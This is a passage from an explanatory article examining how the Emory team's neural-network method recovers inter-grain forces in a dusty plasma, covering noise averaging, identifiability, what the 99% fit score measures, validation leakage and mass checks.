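where $S_k$ are the coefficients of Simpson's rule and $k$ runs over the 17 positions. This is about 1% of the circling grain's acceleration. Both this figure and the 490 for the three-point formula are estimates worked out here from the team's window, time step and simulated tracking error, and so are the figures in the table below. The last two columns give the share of the acceleration that the averaging preserves when a grain oscillates 3 or 25 times a second.

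| Method | Positions used | Time covered (s) | Noise (mm/s²) | Share kept at 3 Hz | Share kept at 25 Hz |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three-point formula, 0.005 s steps | 3 | 0.01 | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Three-point formula, 0.04 s steps | 3 | 0.08 | 7.7 | 95% | 0% |
| Weak form, half the team's window | 9 | 0.04 | 27 | 99% | 46% |
| Weak form, the team's window | 17 | 0.08 | 5.3 | 96% | −3% |

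Most of the improvement comes from the longer window, because an accelerating grain departs much farther from a straight line over 0.08 seconds than over 0.01 seconds, while the tracking error stays the same size. Using all 17 positions reduces the noise by about another third. Position errors that are constant or grow steadily across the window cancel completely, so slow drift of the camera or the trap adds almost no error.

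The estimate depends on the assumed tracking error. If the error were a full pixel, about 0.05 millimetres, the noise would still be around 50 millimetres per second squared after averaging. The team would be unlikely to get such a close fit with that much noise, which is another reason to think the true error is much smaller than a pixel.

The program calculates the forces at each recorded position in the 0.08-second window, then averages them with the same weight as the acceleration, so the average reflects the rapid changes in force as two grains pass. Smoothing the positions first and calculating one force from them would introduce errors at every close pass, because the force is not proportional to distance. In the standard screened formula with a screening length of 0.42 millimetres, for example, the average of the forces at 0.4 and 0.8 millimetres is about two-thirds larger than the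 force at 0.6 millimetres.

### Where the method came from

The Emory team cites the version of the weak form that Gurevich, Reinbold and Grigoriev developed in *Robust and optimal sparse regression for nonlinear PDE models* (2019). They wanted to use noisy measurements to recover equations for quantities that vary in space and time, such as fluid flows. They tested their method on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which contains a fourth derivative, a term even more sensitive to noise than an acceleration. With 1% noise in the data, the error in the equation's coefficients was 0.02%, compared with 50% in earlier work.

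Gurevich and colleagues also found that a window can be too long, because it then averages out the signal along with the noise. A window that is too short leaves too much noise, so the best length depends on how quickly the signal changes. They were estimating a few constant coefficients, whereas the Emory team was fitting entire force curves, so the gain in accuracy and best window length they found don't apply directly to the Emory study.

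Yu and colleagues report that the weak form greatly improved the fit and call it "a necessary part of our methodology". The noise estimates make this plausible. The circling grain's acceleration along one axis has a root-mean-square size of about 335 millimetres per second squared. With noise of 490 added, even the correct forces would explain only about a third of the total squared size of the measured accelerations. Random errors partly cancel over hundreds of thousands of measurements, so training might still find roughly the right forces, but the fit score would barely differ between a good model and a mediocre one.

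### Why the model has no vertical forces

The averaging window covers two of a grain's vertical oscillations, so the upward and downward accelerations nearly cancel. The averaged vertical acceleration is about 3% of its original size, with the sign reversed. Horizontal motion is slower, so it remains after averaging. In two experiments under different conditions, Yu and Burton measured natural frequencies of 0.5 to 3 cycles per second horizontally and 4 to 25 vertically.

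A shorter window would preserve more of this motion but let in more noise. Halving the window would keep 46% of the vertical acceleration, and a height error of 0.016 millimetres would then produce noise of nearly 90 millimetres per second squared. Gravity accelerates a grain at 9,810 millimetres per second squared, and the forces between grains are about a hundred times weaker, so the noise would be about as large as the forces the team wanted to measure.

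The fastest rate Yu and Burton give for their scanner is 500 sweeps a second. At that rate, 16 steps would take 0.032 seconds. A window of that length would keep about 60% of the vertical acceleration, but the noise would still be higher than it is now for horizontal motion.

The averaging also makes it harder for the model to learn how horizontal forces depend on height than how they depend on horizontal distance, which changes more slowly. The force between two grains changes as they bob up and down, and the program accounts for this by using their heights at every position in the window. But if the force rises and falls in step with a 25-cycle oscillation, only about 3% of that variation remains in the averaged acceleration. The model must therefore learn the dependence on height largely from slower changes, such as oscillations that grow and die down over many cycles, and from the small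 variations that remain, added up over many windows.

### The quantity that training minimises

For each grain, window and horizontal direction, the program subtracts the averaged acceleration from the averaged prediction. It then converts the difference $e$ into a penalty called the Huber loss:

$$H(e;\delta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le\delta,\\[2pt] \delta\left(|e|-\tfrac12\delta\right) & \text{if } |e|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

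The penalty grows with the square of the error up to a threshold $\delta$, as in ordinary curve fitting, and linearly above it. An error of $4\delta$ therefore gets seven times the penalty of an error of $\delta$, whereas it would get 16 times the penalty if all errors were squared. This stops a few badly tracked positions from dominating the fit.

Yu and colleagues set the threshold at a quarter of the root-mean-square acceleration, or about 84 mm/s² if that acceleration is 335 mm/s². The reasoning is that a fit score above 0.99 implies a typical error below 10% of the root-mean-square acceleration, so errors more than about 2.5 times that level count as outliers. The team describes the choice as arbitrary.

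The Huber loss reduces the influence of large errors, whether they come from bad measurements or bad predictions. If the model's largest errors occur when grains pass very close together, where the forces are strongest, those moments will have less influence on training. But the fit score uses ordinary squared errors, so large errors still count in full when the team evaluates the model.

Training also includes an L2 penalty, which increases with the squares of the weights in the interaction and environmental networks. Large weights can produce sharp bends that follow the noise in the data, so the penalty favours smoother force curves. It has the most effect where there are few measurements, such as unusual combinations of height and distance. It doesn't favour any particular physical law, but a smooth curve in a region with little data may reflect the penalty as much as the plasma.

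The computer trains the three networks together because training one alone would push it to account for forces that belong to the other two.

### Computing time and mistaken identities

The averaged accelerations and velocities don't depend on the networks' weights, so the program calculates them once, before training starts. It has to recalculate the forces every time the weights change. The weighting function is zero at both ends of the window, so the program evaluates the forces only at the 15 positions in between. For one grain among 15, it runs the environmental network 15 times and the interaction network 210 times per window. One pass through the full 15-grain recording requires about 31 million runs of the interaction network.

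Even so, training typically takes two to three hours on a desktop computer with an Intel 14900 processor, because the networks are so small. The time grows with the square of the number of grains, so if 15 grains take two to three hours, 100 grains recorded for the same length of time would take roughly four to six days. Leaving out distant pairs would shorten this, but the program would then have to track which grains are close enough to include as they move.

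The tracking program can also distort the training by confusing one grain with another. If it swaps two grains that are 0.5 millimetres apart, each track contains a sudden jump, which can add a false acceleration of up to about 450 millimetres per second squared. The false acceleration lasts only while the jump is inside the averaging window, and the Huber loss limits its influence.

The swap does more lasting damage to the size identifiers, and neither the weak form nor the Huber loss can repair it. If a light grain with an average height of 0.23 millimetres and a heavy one at −0.15 swap halfway through the recording, both tracks average about 0.04. The networks then treat the two grains as identical for the entire recording, including the long stretches in which the tracking was correct.

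Yu and Burton tracked groups of 11 and 15 grains for more than 10,000 frames without losing or confusing any, so tracking is manageable with small groups. A grain moving at 38 millimetres per second travels about 0.19 millimetres between sweeps. In a denser cloud, neighbours may be no farther apart than that, so the nearest spot in the next sweep could easily belong to another grain.

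## How does the network separate forces between particles from other influences?

During training, the program adds up the forces between grains, the environmental force and drag, and compares only the total with the recordings. Suppose the interaction network overestimates the outward push from a grain's neighbours by 20 mm/s², and the environmental network overestimates the trap's inward pull by the same amount. The errors cancel in the prediction, so training corrects neither. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a high fit score shows only that the total is right, not that each part is.

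The main safeguard is that the three networks receive different inputs, with as little overlap as possible. The environmental network receives a grain's position but no information about its neighbours. It therefore cannot account for a change in the grain's acceleration when a neighbour has moved but the grain is in the same place. Only the drag term includes velocity, so a force that changes with speed at a given place has to come from drag.

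### How different moments separate the forces

Suppose a grain passes the same point twice at the same velocity. A neighbour is 0.5 millimetres to its left the first time and 0.5 millimetres to its right the second. Everything else is the same. If the grain's acceleration to the right is 150 mm/s² the first time and −50 mm/s² the second, the difference of 200 mm/s² must come from the neighbour. The neighbour's push reverses direction but keeps the same strength, so it accounts for half the difference, or 100 mm/s², each time. All other influences together contribute 50 mm/s² to the right.

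Drag can be identified in a similar way. Suppose a grain passes the same point at 10 and then at 30 millimetres per second, with all its neighbours in the same places. If its acceleration is 24 mm/s² lower on the faster pass, the drag coefficient is 24 divided by the 20 mm/s difference in speed, or 1.2 per second. The environmental force is what remains after subtracting drag and the forces from the neighbours.

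The first comparison depends on the symmetry built into the interaction network. If the network allowed every grain to push its neighbours east with a fixed force, this would look the same in any recording as a steady eastward force from the surroundings.

Real grains never repeat an arrangement exactly, but fitting the same three networks to every moment of the recording still allows approximate comparisons of this kind. For this to work, the grains need to pass through each region with their neighbours in different places and at different velocities. The next three cases show what can go wrong otherwise. They are worked out here from the equation of motion, not taken from the team's paper.

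### Springs that look like a trap

Imagine that every grain repels every other with a force proportional to their separation, like a spring in reverse. If $k$ is the strength of this reduced force, the total on grain $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\ne i}k(\vec\rho_i-\vec\rho_j)=kN(\vec\rho_i-\vec R),$$

where $N$ is the number of grains and $\vec R$ is their average position (their centre of mass, if they are equally heavy). The positions of the individual neighbours have dropped out. If the centre stays still, the total depends only on the grain's own position, so the environmental network can produce exactly the same force. With a negative $k$, the grains attract each other and the result looks like a trap.

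Statisticians know this problem from simpler models. The 2026 paper *Recursive Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Interacting Particle Systems using Virtual Particles* includes a simulation of particles on a line with a trap of strength 1.2 and a spring-like attraction of strength 0.5. The quantity the method optimises determines only their sum, 1.7, so a trap of strength 1.7 with no attraction would do equally well.

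*Parameter Estimation for the McKean-Vlasov Stochastic Differential Equation* (2021) gives a formula for a similar model that shows what would resolve the ambiguity. If the estimated trap strength is wrong by $e_1$ and the interaction strength by $e_2$, the evidence against them at each moment is proportional to

$$(e_1+e_2)^2V+e_1^2M^2,$$

after some rearrangement, where $V$ is the variance of the particles' positions and $M$ is their mean position, measured from the centre of the trap. If the mean stays at zero, opposite errors cancel completely. If it moves, the second term counts against them.

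In the plasma, the grains' centre probably moves only a little. If the grains are identical, exert equal and opposite forces on each other, and sit in a trap whose pull is proportional to distance, the forces between them don't affect the centre's motion. Drag would then tend to bring the centre to rest, unless the swirling ions kept it going. Differences in grain size, non-reciprocal forces and irregularities in the trap help to keep it moving. In the 15-grain recording, a grain's horizontal position typically varies by 2.24 millimetres. If the grains moved independently, their centre would vary by about a quarter of that, or 0.6 millimetres, but repulsion keeps them spread out, so the actual variation is probably smaller.

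A rough calculation suggests that errors in the two networks could largely cancel and go unnoticed. A grain circling twice a second needs an inward acceleration of about 158 mm/s² for each millimetre of radius. Suppose the environmental network makes the trap too strong by a tenth of this, and the interaction network compensates with a false spring-like repulsion. If the grains' centre is 0.3 millimetres from the middle of the trap, the predicted acceleration is wrong by only about 5 mm/s², which is roughly the estimated noise in the averaged accelerations.

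The false repulsion, divided among 15 grains, is about 1.1 mm/s² per millimetre of separation. The table compares it with the standard screened formula for two of the lightest grains, assuming each carries 10,000 extra electrons and the screening length is 0.42 millimetres.

| Separation (mm) | Screened repulsion (mm/s²) | False spring-like repulsion (mm/s²) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 154 | 0.5 |
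| 1.2 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.04 | 3.2 |

The error hardly matters at close range but is far larger than the true force at 3 millimetres. The team estimated charges and screening lengths from separations between 0.3 and 1.2 millimetres, which avoids the largest errors. But at 1.2 millimetres the false force would still be about 14% of the true one and would make the screening length look somewhat too long. A physicist could also spot such an error because it grows with distance, while a real screened force fades.

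When two ways of dividing the forces fit almost equally well, the choice between them can depend on the random starting weights or the L2 penalty, neither of which has anything to do with the plasma. The team trained ten models on different parts of each recording and used the spread of their predictions as error bars. A wide spread could indicate this problem. But if all ten models make the same mistake, the error bars won't reflect it, and Yu and colleagues note that their error bars exclude bias in the model.

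### A crystal that turns as one piece

If the grains form a rigid pattern that rotates at a constant rate $\omega$, each grain's velocity and acceleration depend only on its position:

$$\dot{\vec\rho}_i=\omega(-y_i,x_i),\qquad \ddot{\vec\rho}_i=-\omega^2(x_i,y_i).$$

The environmental network could therefore fit the recording perfectly with an inward pull of $\omega^2$ times the distance from the centre, while the networks for drag and for forces between grains gave zero. In reality, the trap pulls harder than this, the grains' repulsion cancels part of the pull, and the swirling ions push the grains round against drag.

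If eight grains sit in a rigid pattern, knowing the drag coefficient would not be enough to find the interaction law, because the grains have at most 28 separations and these never change. Even at those separations, stronger repulsion combined with a stronger trap can produce the same pattern. Small vibrations of the grains would add some information, but only about separations close to those in the pattern.

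The team needed both the magnet and about nine or more grains so that the group would keep rearranging itself and a grain could return to the same region with different neighbours around it. Large movements alone would not have been enough. In a rigid crystal, a grain circling 3 millimetres from the centre has a standard deviation of 2.1 millimetres along each axis, about as large as the spread in the 15-grain recording, but its neighbours stay the same.

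Drag can be hard to identify even when the separations between grains change. If the inner grains circle faster than the outer ones, but every grain passes a given point at the same velocity, drag is still a function of position. To identify drag, grains have to pass the same point at different velocities, for example after a close encounter knocks one off its usual path.

An error in the drag would barely change the fit score. In the 15-grain recording, the standard formula for Epstein drag gives coefficients of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 per second. Drag would therefore slow a grain moving at 38 mm/s by 27 to 43 mm/s², which is less than a tenth of the acceleration that keeps the grain on its circular path. Because the score depends on squared errors, leaving out drag would lower it by less than 0.01 for such a grain, even if the other networks did not compensate.

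### Drag in a moving gas

In a steady gas current with velocity $\vec u$, drag splits into ordinary drag and a push that the environmental network absorbs:

$$-\gamma_i(\dot{\vec\rho}_i-\vec u)=-\gamma_i\dot{\vec\rho}_i+\gamma_i\vec u.$$

A current of 5 mm/s would add about 5 mm/s² to the environmental force on a light grain. This does not distort the estimated drag coefficient or the forces between grains, but it means the learned environmental force is not a direct measurement of the electric field or the push of the ions.

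Grains of different sizes might help to separate these contributions. The acceleration from a gas current is inversely proportional to a grain's diameter. The acceleration from an electric field is proportional to charge divided by mass, so it would be inversely proportional to the square of the diameter if charge were proportional to diameter. But the team could not safely assume that charge was proportional to diameter, because it was trying to find out how charge depends on size.

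### Height and size

The networks' inputs still overlap in two places. The interaction and environmental networks both use a grain's current height, and all three networks use its size identifier. Because the identifier stays constant throughout a recording, the environmental network cannot use it to reproduce a force that changes when a neighbour moves.

Height could do so in principle, because a close neighbour may also push the grain up or down. The effect is probably small. If a grain naturally bobs 25 times a second, a steady vertical push of 100 mm/s² would shift it by only 0.004 millimetres, while its height usually varies by about 0.12 millimetres. At 4 oscillations a second, the low end of the range Yu and Burton measured in similar experiments, the shift would be 0.16 millimetres and could matter.

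The effects of height and size are harder to separate, because light grains spend most of their time higher up than heavy ones. If their heights never overlapped, a force that depended on height and one that depended on size could fit the data equally well. To compare grains of different sizes under the same plasma conditions, the team calculated the forces as if all the grains were at a height of 0.03 millimetres. In the 15-grain recording, this is about 0.2 millimetres below the average height of the light grains and 0.18 millimetres above that of the heavy ones.

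If the heights followed a bell curve with a typical variation of 0.12 millimetres, a light grain would be that low in about one sweep in 20. Two particular light grains would both be that low in about one sweep in 500, or 20 sweeps in the whole recording, and they would not always be close enough to affect each other much. The network can use data from nearby heights and from other pairs, but its estimates at 0.03 millimetres depend partly on how smoothly it extends the force curves. The grains in the 18-grain recording varied in height by only 0.033 millimetres, so the different sizes probably overlapped even less in height, unless their average heights were also closer together.

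### What mathematical theory requires

Mathematicians have studied when trajectories determine an interaction law uniquely. *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data* (Lu, Maggioni and colleagues, 2018) starts with a model in which each agent's velocity is the sum of its neighbours' influences, which depend only on distance, divided by the number of agents $N$. As in the plasma, an observer sees the total effect on each agent but not the individual influences.

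The proof requires what they call a coercivity condition. Let $h(r)$ be an error in the estimated influence at separation $r$. There must be a constant $c$ greater than zero such that every possible error satisfies

$$c\,\big\langle h(r)^2\big\rangle\;\le\;\Big\langle\Big|\frac1N\sum_{j\ne i}h(r_{ij})\,\hat r_{ij}\Big|^2\Big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote averages over the observed motion, and $\hat r_{ij}$ is the direction between two agents. The left-hand side measures the error in the law, and the right-hand side measures the resulting error in the agents' total velocities. The condition therefore rules out errors that cancel in every agent's total velocity. If $c$ is very small, an error in the law may barely change these totals, and noise can hide it.

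*On the identifiability of interaction functions in systems of interacting particles* (2019) reports that this condition is sufficient for unique recovery, becomes necessary as the number of particles goes to infinity, and can be checked numerically from data. A similar calculation for the Emory model, including the environmental and drag terms, could show which combinations of errors the recordings do not rule out.

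Even when the condition holds, it guarantees accuracy only at separations that the agents reach. Lu and colleagues found larger errors at separations that rarely occurred in their simulations. In the plasma, the learned force is therefore least reliable at very short distances, which the grains rarely reach because they repel each other.

Lu and colleagues also tested how many trajectories they needed. They simulated seven particles that repel each other at short range, attract each other at long range, and soon settle into crystal-like patterns. They recovered the interaction law with an error of about 7% from either many short trajectories or a few long ones. A single trajectory did not seem to be enough, however long, because the particles stopped forming new arrangements.

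Each Emory model also learns from a single recording, but the swirling ions keep the grains moving. In a system that keeps moving through its possible arrangements, one long trajectory can substitute for several short ones. If the grains took two seconds to reach an arrangement unrelated to the previous one, a 49.4-second recording would be equivalent to about 25 short ones. The two-second figure is a guess, based on drag slowing a grain substantially in about one second. Li and Lu (2020), in *On the coercivity condition in the learning of interacting particle systems*, proved the coercivity condition for a class of randomly moving systems whose relative positions explore all their possible arrangements, which those in a rigid crystal do not.

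Forces from the surroundings make it harder to infer how particles interact. When Lu and colleagues extended their method to accelerations, they assumed that the forces not caused by other agents were known. In *Learning particle swarming models from data with Gaussian processes* (2021), Feng, Kulick and colleagues estimated unknown friction parameters together with the interaction law. *Nonparametric estimation for interacting particle systems* (2020) proves that, for a model of very many particles, one can recover the interaction without knowing the external force beforehand. But the proof doesn't establish how quickly the estimate improves with more data.

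The closest result to the Emory problem is in *Learning interacting particle systems from unlabeled data*, where Wei and Lu (2026) estimated an external force and an interaction together. Their method requires the two to be only weakly correlated. In a trap, a grain near the edge has most of its neighbours on its inner side, so they push it outwards while the trap pulls it inwards. In a crystal at rest, the two forces cancel exactly. When the grains move, the neighbours' push varies while the trap's pull at a given place stays the same, so the two forces can be separated.

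Wei and Lu also found that the interaction is harder to recover than the external force, because the data contain only the combined effect of many neighbours. In their model, the difficulty increases with the number of particles. This result doesn't apply directly to the plasma, because they divide each interaction by the number of particles and the Emory equation does not. Screening also limits how many neighbours affect a particle at any moment, so the effect of a single close pass can still stand out.

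None of these theorems covers the full Emory model, which combines non-reciprocal forces, grains of unknown mass, an unknown environmental force and neural networks. Wei and Lu proved their error bound for potentials built from a fixed set of formulas and left neural networks to future work. Evidence that the team separated the forces correctly therefore has to come from testing the learned forces, for example by checking whether the drag coefficients and the forces between grains give the same masses.

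## What does the accuracy above 99% measure?

In Emory University's announcement of the results, Nemenman said of the forces between grains, "We can describe these forces with an accuracy of more than 99%." This figure is a fit score, R², which measures how closely the model reproduces each grain's total horizontal acceleration in stretches of the recording that the team kept out of training. A score of 0.99 means a typical error of about 10%, not 1%, in the sum of all the forces on a grain. The score does not separately measure the accuracy of the forces between grains. The team's 2023 conference abstract, *Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning*, states the result more exactly, giving 99% as the share of the variance in acceleration that the model accounts for.

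### How the score works

For each grain and horizontal direction, the program compares two averages over the same 0.08-second window: the acceleration $a$ from the recorded positions and the model's prediction $\hat a$. The score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\langle(\hat a-a)^2\rangle}{\langle a^2\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over all the grains, both directions and all the windows in the test data. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always predicts zero acceleration scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

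Textbooks usually subtract the mean from the measured values in the denominator, so that a score of 0 corresponds to always guessing the mean. The team uses the raw squares, which can inflate the score if the signal contains a large constant part. Here it makes almost no difference, because a grain's average acceleration, its change in velocity divided by the time taken, is small. If a grain moves at 38 millimetres per second at the start of a 4.94-second test and at the same speed in the opposite direction at the end, its average acceleration is about 15 mm/s². With the typical acceleration of 335 mm/s² estimated earlier for a circling grain, subtracting the mean would shrink the denominator by 0.2% and leave a score of 0.9919 unchanged to four decimal places.

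A more serious worry is that the measured acceleration comes from the same positions that the model takes as inputs. A network that received all 17 positions in a window at once could learn the formula for the averaged acceleration and score 1 without representing any forces. The team's networks cannot do this because they calculate the forces at each moment from the positions at that moment alone, and the program then averages the results with fixed weights. The only term that uses velocity is drag, which has just one adjustable coefficient per grain.

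### Ten tests on each recording

The team used ten-fold cross-validation. It cut the 49.4-second recording of 15 grains into ten consecutive blocks of 4.94 seconds and trained ten models, each on a different set of nine blocks. It then tested each model on the remaining block, which contains nearly 30,000 acceleration values. The published score is the average of the ten test scores, so it doesn't show whether one block scored much lower than the others. For example, nine scores of 0.995 and one of 0.964 would also average 0.9919, the score for this recording.

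The table gives the R² scores that Yu and colleagues report for the five recordings. The vertical movement is the standard deviation of a grain's height, averaged over the grains. The last column, the square root of 1 − R², is the typical error as a fraction of the typical acceleration.

| Grains | Gas pressure (Pa) | Vertical movement (mm) | Test R² | Typical error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.9949 | 7.1% |
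| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.9921 | 8.9% |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.082 | 0.9912 | 9.4% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.9919 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 0.033 | 0.9963 | 6.1% |

The square root matters because R² compares squared quantities. An error of 10% becomes 1% when squared, so a model with errors of 10% scores 0.99. A typical error below 1% would require a score above 0.9999.

These percentages are relative to the typical acceleration over the whole test, not to the acceleration at each moment. If the typical acceleration is 335 mm/s², an error of 9% is about 30 mm/s². That is half the true value for a grain near the centre of the trap that is accelerating at only 60 mm/s². With the charge and screening length assumed earlier, it is also about a fifth of the acceleration that screened repulsion gives two light grains 0.5 millimetres apart, and more than three times the acceleration it gives them at 1.2 millimetres.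 The model can therefore learn the weaker forces only by combining data from many moments, so that the errors partly cancel. Yu and colleagues state that their model is accurate enough to infer interactions only at separations below 1.2 millimetres.

Comparing scores between recordings requires care because the denominator differs. With the same error of 30 mm/s², a recording with a typical acceleration of 200 mm/s² would have a score of only 0.978. Still, the fit doesn't get worse as the number of grains increases, and the two recordings with the least vertical movement have the two highest scores. This pattern would make sense if much of the error came from the way the forces depend on height, which the averaging window makes hard to learn. Five recordings are too few to rule out coincidence, especially since the pressure also varied.

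Random tracking errors probably explain little of the shortfall from a perfect score. The noise estimated earlier for the averaged acceleration, 5.3 mm/s², would lower R² by only about 0.0003, whereas the shortfall in the 15-grain recording is 0.0081. The team's simulation, which included random tracking errors of the size assumed in that estimate, scored 0.9989. The rest of the error in the experiments could come from physical effects the model leaves out, forces it has not learned accurately, or non-random tracking errors such as pixel-locking.

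### A good total with a poor part

Suppose the forces between grains account for 10% of the variance in acceleration, and the surroundings and drag account for the other 90%. Suppose also that the model fits the effects of the surroundings and drag perfectly, but fits the forces between grains with an R² of only 0.9. The squared error is then 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the total variance, so the overall R² is 0.99. But the typical error in the combined force from a grain's neighbours is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of that force's standard deviation. The errors in the individual forces could be larger.

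More generally, if one kind of force supplies a share $v$ of the variance, varies independently of the others, and is the only source of error, then

$$R^2_{\text{total}}=1-v\,(1-R^2_{\text{part}}).$$

The next table uses this formula to show how poorly a model could reproduce one kind of force and still reach a total of 0.99.

| Share of the variance | Lowest R² for that force | Typical error in that force |
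|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.98 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 32% |
| 2% | 0.50 | 71% |
| 1% | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the model could omit the force and still score high. Drag on a circling grain is about as small as the force in that row, so a high score is almost no evidence that the drag coefficients are right.

Even these limits assume that errors in different forces don't cancel. If the model infers a trap that is too strong and a false repulsion between grains, for example, the two errors can offset each other, and both may be larger than the limits in the table.

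A comparison with a model that has no interaction network would be informative. In the example above, that model would score 0.90, and the rise to 0.99 would show that adding the interactions had removed nine-tenths of the remaining squared error. If the model without interactions scored 0.98 instead, 0.99 would be much weaker evidence about the forces between grains.

Yu opens his dissertation by warning that a perfect prediction can lead people to believe falsely that they know the physics. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' paths very accurately using epicycles, small circles whose centres travel around larger ones, but their scheme put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Nobody has true values for the forces in a dusty plasma to check the model against, so Yu argues for inferring the same quantity in several independent ways and seeing whether the results agree, as the team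 did with the grains' masses.

### Why the score does not measure forecasting

To predict the acceleration at one moment, the program uses the recorded positions of all the grains throughout the averaging window, including those from the following 0.04 seconds. "Prediction" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in a weather forecast, because the program does not have to work out where the grains will go next.

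A forecast would calculate the grains' accelerations from their positions and velocities at one moment, move them forward by a short time step, and repeat the process from the new positions. Small errors would build up. An acceleration error of 30 mm/s² in a constant direction would displace a grain by 0.15 mm after a tenth of a second and by 0.6 mm, the distance between close neighbours, after a fifth. Errors that change direction would build up more slowly, but a displaced grain is also at the wrong distance from its neighbours, which changes the forces on all of them. A forecast would also need the grains' future heights, which the model cannot predict.

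A poor long-range forecast would not by itself show that the learned forces were wrong. If tiny differences in the grains' positions grow rapidly, as they do in chaotic motion, even the exact force law would fail to predict individual tracks for long. Short forecasts would be more informative because they would show whether the acceleration errors cancel or build up over time.

### How strict was the test?

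Using consecutive blocks made the test much stricter than a random split would have. Successive averaging windows share 16 of their 17 positions. If the team had divided the windows into ten groups at random, about 99% of the test windows would have had an immediate neighbour in the training data. The model could then have scored well by fitting details of particular moments, including their noise.

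This problem, known as leakage, is common in work with recordings. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that random splits of overlapping windows can put nearly identical samples on both sides of the split. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes the same problem with weather data, where neighbouring hours are alike, and lists keeping whole days or weeks together as one remedy. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a wind-speed study in which an inappropriate split changed the accuracy by 20.5%.

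Some leakage remains at the edges of the Emory blocks. The team's formulas leave no gap between blocks, so the last windows before a boundary overlap with the first ones after it. At each edge, 16 test windows share at least one position with a training window. A test block with two such edges has 32 of these overlapping windows out of roughly 986, or about 3%. Even if the model made no errors in them, removing them would lower the score of the 15-grain recording only from 0.9919 to about 0.9916. The grains' arrangement also changes gradually, so moments slightly farther from an edge still resemble the training data. Leaving out a second or so on each side of the test block would show whether this resemblance affects the score.

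The size identifier is another small leak, because the team averaged each grain's height over the entire recording, including the test block. *Setting the Standard* (2025), a guide to preparing climate data, recommends splitting the data before any such processing. The test block supplies only a tenth of the average, so if a grain's mean height in that block differed by 0.05 millimetres from its mean in the others, the identifier would shift by 0.005 millimetres. That would hardly affect the model's ability to tell light grains from heavy ones, whose identifiers differ by nearly 0.4 millimetres. The identifier also contains no information about the horizontal accelerations the model has to predict. Calculating it from the nine training blocks alone would remove the doubt.

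Researchers who use test scores to choose a model's design may pick one that happens to suit the test data. Ten-fold cross-validation uses every part of the recording for testing, so no untouched part remains for a final check. But Yu's design choices changed R² by only about 0.001, and the lowest of the five scores would still be slightly above 0.99 if reduced by that amount.

The blocks are less effective at detecting slow changes in the plasma. The team split the recording by time partly to check for such drift, but eight of the ten test blocks have training data both before and after them. If conditions changed steadily, a model trained on data from both sides would learn roughly the average conditions, which would suit the middle of the recording well. The model would fit the first and last blocks worse, but they make up only a fifth of the published average. Training on the first half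 of the recording and testing on the second would test for drift more strictly.

### New grains and new plasmas

Each of the ten models for a recording was trained on data from the same grains in the same plasma as the test block, so the scores don't show how well a model would work on another recording. By the standard in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines*, cross-validation is invalid whenever windows from one recording appear in both training and test data, even when the data are split by blocks.

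Whether testing on parts of the same recording is a flaw depends on the claim. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), which examines models of small drones, treats a cross-validation score as an estimate for one way of dividing the data, not as a general property of a model. A model meant for new flights needs to be tested on new flights. The Emory team mainly wanted to measure the forces in each plasma it had recorded, so testing on other parts of the same recording is reasonable. The scores would only weakly support a claim that the model had found a law for dusty plasmas in general.

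Testing the model on a new grain within the same recording would be easier. The program could train on the accelerations of 14 grains and predict those of the fifteenth, while still using the fifteenth grain's position to calculate its effect on the others. According to *Model validation in machine learning*, a claim about diagnosing new patients likewise requires keeping each patient's records entirely in either the training set or the test set. The plasma test would show whether average height captures what distinguishes one grain from another. The test would be fairly easy to pass for one of the five similar grains labelled 8.00 micrometres in the 15-grain recording, and harder for a grain with no close match.

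### What the error bars leave out

The error bars on the team's force curves show the standard deviation of the ten models' predictions. According to Yu and colleagues, they cover the variation between models and the effect of plasma fluctuations during the recording.

They probably understate even the random part of the uncertainty, because any two of the models share eight of their nine training blocks and so tend to give similar results. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) makes the related point, for ship data, that scores from overlapping training sets are not independent.

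A simple average shows how large the effect can be. Ten independent measurements, each with a typical error of 10, have an average with an uncertainty of about 3.2. But ten averages that each leave out a different measurement have a standard deviation of only about 1.1. By the same reasoning, which statisticians call the jackknife, the random uncertainty in the learned forces could be nearly three times the published error bars. The true factor is probably smaller, because each network starts from random weights, which adds variation unrelated to the data and widens the error bars.

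The error bars also exclude bias, whether from leaving out three-body forces or from measurement errors. If the camera's calibration made every horizontal distance 2% too long, all ten models would learn accelerations and reduced forces that were 2% too large. Their results would still match one another, and R² would be the same, because the measured accelerations in the test data would also be 2% too large.

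## How was each separate force checked?

The fit score covers only the sum of the forces on a grain, so Yu and colleagues estimated each grain's mass separately from two of the forces. The first estimate comes from the grain's drag coefficient, which gives its diameter and from that its mass. The second comes from the forces between grains, because a heavier grain accelerates less under the same force. If training had assigned part of one force to the wrong network, the two masses would probably disagree.

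### Mass from drag

Epstein's theory describes the drag on a sphere in a gas so thin that the atoms hit it one at a time. The drag force grows with the sphere's cross-section, and so with the square of its diameter, while its mass grows with the cube. The drag coefficient, which is the force divided by speed and mass, is therefore inversely proportional to the diameter. For melamine-formaldehyde spheres in argon,

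$$\gamma=\frac{12.2\,P}{d},$$

where $P$ is the gas pressure in pascals, $d$ is the diameter in micrometres and $\gamma$ is in units of one per second. A grain 12.8 micrometres across at 1 pascal has a coefficient of 12.2/12.8, or about 0.95 per second.

The team used the formula in reverse. The drag network gives $\gamma$, the formula gives the diameter, and the plastic's density $D$ of 1,510 kilograms per cubic metre gives the mass:

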